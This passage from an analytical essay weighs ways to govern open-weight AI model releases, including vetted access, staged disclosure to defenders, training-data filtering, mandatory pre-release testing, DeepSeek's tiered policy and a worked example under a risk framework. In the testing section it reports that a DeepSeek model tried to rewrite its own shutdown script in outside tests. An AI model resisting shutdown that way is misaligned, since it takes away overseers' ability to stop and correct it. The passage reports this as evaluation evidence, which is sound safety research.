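Structured access can also be a lasting arrangement. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, looked for other ways to achieve the goals of publishing models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, draw on that work to argue that controlled downloads and access for vetted researchers preserve many of the benefits of openness, such as outside scrutiny, without the full risk.

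Özcan and colleagues describe two versions. With verified downloads, someone checks an applicant's credentials and security before handing over the weights, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. In a sandbox, researchers can experiment with a model on a controlled system but can't download the weights. The table shows roughly how each arrangement affects the four freedoms.

| Arrangement | Run for any purpose (0) | Study and change (1) | Copy (2) | Share changed versions (3) |
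|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online service | Within the operator's rules | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning service | Within the operator's rules | Partly | No | No |
| Research sandbox | Approved research only | Partly | No | No |
| Verified download | Approved purposes only | Mostly | No | No |
| Published weights, permissive licence | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

Structured access works well for studying questions that somebody has already thought of. A university team that wants to know why a model deceives people can get the access it needs. A hobbyist with a strange idea and no institution probably can't, and Hayek's and Zittrain's case for openness depends on such people. So vetted access reduces uncertainty about known dangers much more than it reveals unexpected benefits.

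Verified downloads also become less secure as more people receive the weights. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 recipients and 63% with 1,000. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked about a week after its announcement. Verified downloads therefore suit a few dozen laboratories better than a whole research community.

Z.ai has tried to keep a little control over GLM-5.3 after publishing it. The licence lets almost anyone do almost anything with the model, but a company that sells access to it and takes in more than $10 billion a year must first pass a security review by Z.ai. As with RAIL, criminals can ignore the licence. The review might still make the largest hosts watch for abuse, and it limits freedom 0 for very few companies.

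### Publishing some parts and withholding others

Open-weight releases usually omit the training data, and Willison (2026) found almost nothing of interest even in Inkling's documentation of it. Someone worried about misuse would rather the developer kept the weights private and published the test results, data descriptions and safety tools. Outsiders could then check many of the developer's claims. They would have the four freedoms to run, study, modify and share the published tools, but not the model.

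A developer can also publish a smaller model and withhold the large one. Z.ai published both, and noze reports that people downloaded the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash almost five times as often as the large one. This suggests that withholding only the largest model would still leave many users with a model they want. It doesn't prove that Flash is good enough for most purposes, because Flash also needs less hardware and has a simpler licence.

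A more elaborate method, split deployment, runs part of a model on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server, so the developer can still cut off access. Casper and colleagues point out that constant communication between the two parts makes this slow, and that nobody knows how well it would protect the private part of a very large model. Another method would let people run an encrypted model without seeing its weights, but it currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has at least ten thousand times as many.

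### Warning defenders first

A developer can release a model that finds software flaws much as researchers disclose the flaws themselves, by giving a private warning before publication. The developer lets selected makers of important software use the model first, they repair the flaws it finds, and the developer then publishes the weights.

Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and, according to Axios, offered to scan the code of open source projects. It also published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 such projects, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. But noze dates the release of the weights to 25 August, 11 days after the announcement and three days earlier than planned. Fixing a flaw can take much longer than that, as PHP's programmers needed 71 days to fix their most urgent one.

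A better notice period would depend on the progress of repairs. Axios reports that Z.ai considered more than 1,000 of the flaws critical or high in severity. If programmers could fix 20 of those a day, which is optimistic by the standards of Anthropic's Glasswing programme, 1,000 would take 50 days. The developer could wait until an agreed share of the flaws had been fixed, with a final date so that one slow project couldn't block the release. More notice achieves little if nobody is free to do the work. Lambert cites a report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were already strained in October, though he takes this as a sign that the system is working.

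This delay produces knowledge and gives defenders time to make repairs, each of which reduces the harm a later release can do. All four freedoms remain intact once the wait is over. The main weakness is that the developer decides who counts as a defender. Large companies are easy to invite, while a volunteer who maintains a small but important program may not be told. Governments may also dislike a foreign company choosing who learns first about flaws in their software. Early warning would help much less with a model that is dangerous in biology.

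### Can developers make the weights themselves safer?

The most promising technical safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers recently tried this with texts relevant to biological weapons. Casper and colleagues report that the resulting models had much less knowledge of the subject and were much harder to train on it later than models with ordinary safeguards. In one experiment, the filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues say that filtered models did just as well on unrelated tasks.

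Thinking Machines plausibly suggests that filtering training data works for biology because much of the field consists of particular experimental results, which a model can't easily work out and has to read somewhere. Filtering has been less successful with narrow scientific topics and with general habits such as refusing harmful requests. OpenAI's version didn't work well for gpt-oss.

Nobody yet knows how to predict which abilities a set of training data will produce. A highly capable model may reconstruct some of what its developer removed from its training data, and many models can now look up missing information. Hacking data is especially difficult to filter because people who repair software need much of the same knowledge as people who attack it. Moonshot says it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but we can't know from that how much ability the model lost, or how much of the lost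 ability would have helped defenders.

Other researchers try to make a finished model resist harmful changes. The inventors of these methods often report strong results, but Casper and colleagues find that outside testers have usually undone the protection with a modest amount of further training. Methods that resisted longer tended to make the model worse at ordinary tasks. It isn't clear that any of them can make misuse hard enough to matter. Researchers have also tried training a model so that its developer can remove selected abilities before release, though Tse and colleagues note that this has worked only on a small scale.

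A third line of work tries to identify models after release, by hiding marks in the weights or inferring which model a new one descends from. This could show researchers where open models go and what people do with them, which is otherwise hard to learn after publication. It doesn't directly prevent misuse, and people can remove the marks with some effort.

Filtering leaves all four software freedoms intact, whereas a model that truly resisted modification would restrict freedom 1, the freedom to study and change the program. Filtering also seems to work best in biology, where giving defenders early warning is least effective.

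### Mandatory tests before release

Under a mandatory scheme, a law would define which models need testing. The developer would give the model to a government institute or an approved company, and a regulator would use the results to decide whether to allow the release, delay it or require changes. Özcan and colleagues want public safety institutes to set the thresholds and methods. They point to the British institute's work on "safety cases", in which a developer states exactly why a system is safe enough and supplies evidence that outsiders can check.

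The rules could apply to open and closed models alike, but testers would have to examine an open model without its filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an outside test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them. Testers of open models should also retrain them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported doing this before release.

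DeepSeek, one of China's main publishers of open weights, adopted its own testing policy on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* gives the policy's rules for each tier.

| Tier | The model's ability in a field | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
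|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | A passed safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and a committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the frontier | The committee's approval, a sufficient safety margin and a written internal record |

DeepSeek approves online services and open weights separately, and tests every candidate for open release without the service's filters. Both practices improve on publishing first and testing later. But the committee consists mainly of DeepSeek's own staff, and its records are internal. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit. The tiers also depend on what other companies have released, so if Moonshot published a more dangerous model, an L2 model at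 DeepSeek could become L1 without being any safer.

A mandatory scheme would take the decision away from the developer. It would also produce useful knowledge, some of it reassuring. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July 2026 American and British testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 hacking tasks, and it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choice on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

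But a test result applies to only one version of a model. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and in the company's own tests the score on a related hacking benchmark rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any important change. A law can make Z.ai retest, but it can't make an anonymous person who fine-tunes a published copy do so.

This creates a problem for freedom 3. If everyone who shares a modified model has to test it first, sharing requires permission, but without a testing requirement, a developer can publish a harmless model and leave someone else to make it dangerous. The EU treats people who significantly change a model's abilities or risks as providers in their own right. That is sensible, but finding out whether a change is significant may require a test.

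Tests also miss uses that nobody imagined. Supporters of restriction worry that a passing result will create false confidence, and opponents complain that regulators will measure the harms they imagine and leave out benefits that nobody foresaw. Both objections are right about general tests of whether a model is good for the world, but they are weaker against a test for one catastrophic ability.

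A more practical objection is that fixed testing costs fall hardest on small developers. If testing costs $2 million per model, it adds 0.4% to a training budget of $500 million but 40% to one of $5 million. Large companies could afford this and might welcome the burden on smaller competitors. A government could pay for the tests, or exempt models well below the frontier, for which Tse and colleagues recommend simpler checks. But an exemption shouldn't depend on the training budget alone, since GLM-5.3 shows how much fine-tuning can add to an existing model.

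### One model under the November 2026 framework

The framework by Tse and colleagues combines most of these options. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai. The framework has six stages, and the developer makes nearly all the decisions. Suppose a medium-sized company has trained a programming model called Heron and wants to publish it.

In the first stage, risk identification, the company lists what changes once Heron is public. The company will no longer see who uses the model, other people can remove its safeguards and share the result, and flaws in Heron will spread to products built on it. The list leaves out loss of human control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk.

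Next, the company sets its thresholds. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines give early warning. To decide where Heron stands, the company considers four factors together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do at its most dangerous, and how well society can cope. Thresholds should be lower for an open model than for a closed one.

For the risk analysis, the company and outside auditors train a version of Heron to be as dangerous as they can make it. Suppose this version completes 30 of 100 simulated cyberattacks, while the best existing open model completes 10 and the best closed model completes 45.

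The company then rates the model's risk as green, yellow or red. A green model is safe enough to publish even if people modify it maliciously, a yellow one is suitable only for restricted or staged release, and a red one stays unpublished until the company has reassessed it. Heron has crossed no red line but is well ahead of other open models, so the company rates it yellow.

Risk mitigation comes fifth in the framework, but some of it should have started earlier. Filtering Heron's training data, for example, would now require training the model again. The company instead offers a monitored service and gives software makers early access. Six months later, the software makers have fixed most of the flaws Heron can find, and a rival has published a model that completes 28 of the simulated attacks. The company moves Heron to green and publishes it, because releasing the same model now adds much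 less risk.

The last stage, governance, covers the company's internal reviews, its published test results, and checks by hosting sites and other developers. These continue after release, when the company can no longer control what happens to Heron.

The procedure would reveal a lot about Heron before publication. Users of the green version would have all four freedoms if its licence allowed them, while users of the yellow service would have hardly any. But the framework relies on an overall judgement and gives no numbers, so another honest company might have rated Heron green on the first day. If many developers each made that judgement, the most optimistic one would again decide for everybody.

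It is also unclear whose ability to cope should count. American banks may have fixed their software in those six months while hospitals in poorer countries had not, and the weights would become available to people attacking either. Another reason for caution is that Z.ai helped write the framework, which presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. If the company later decided that Heron belonged in red, it could warn people and help them repair their systems, but it couldn't take the model back.
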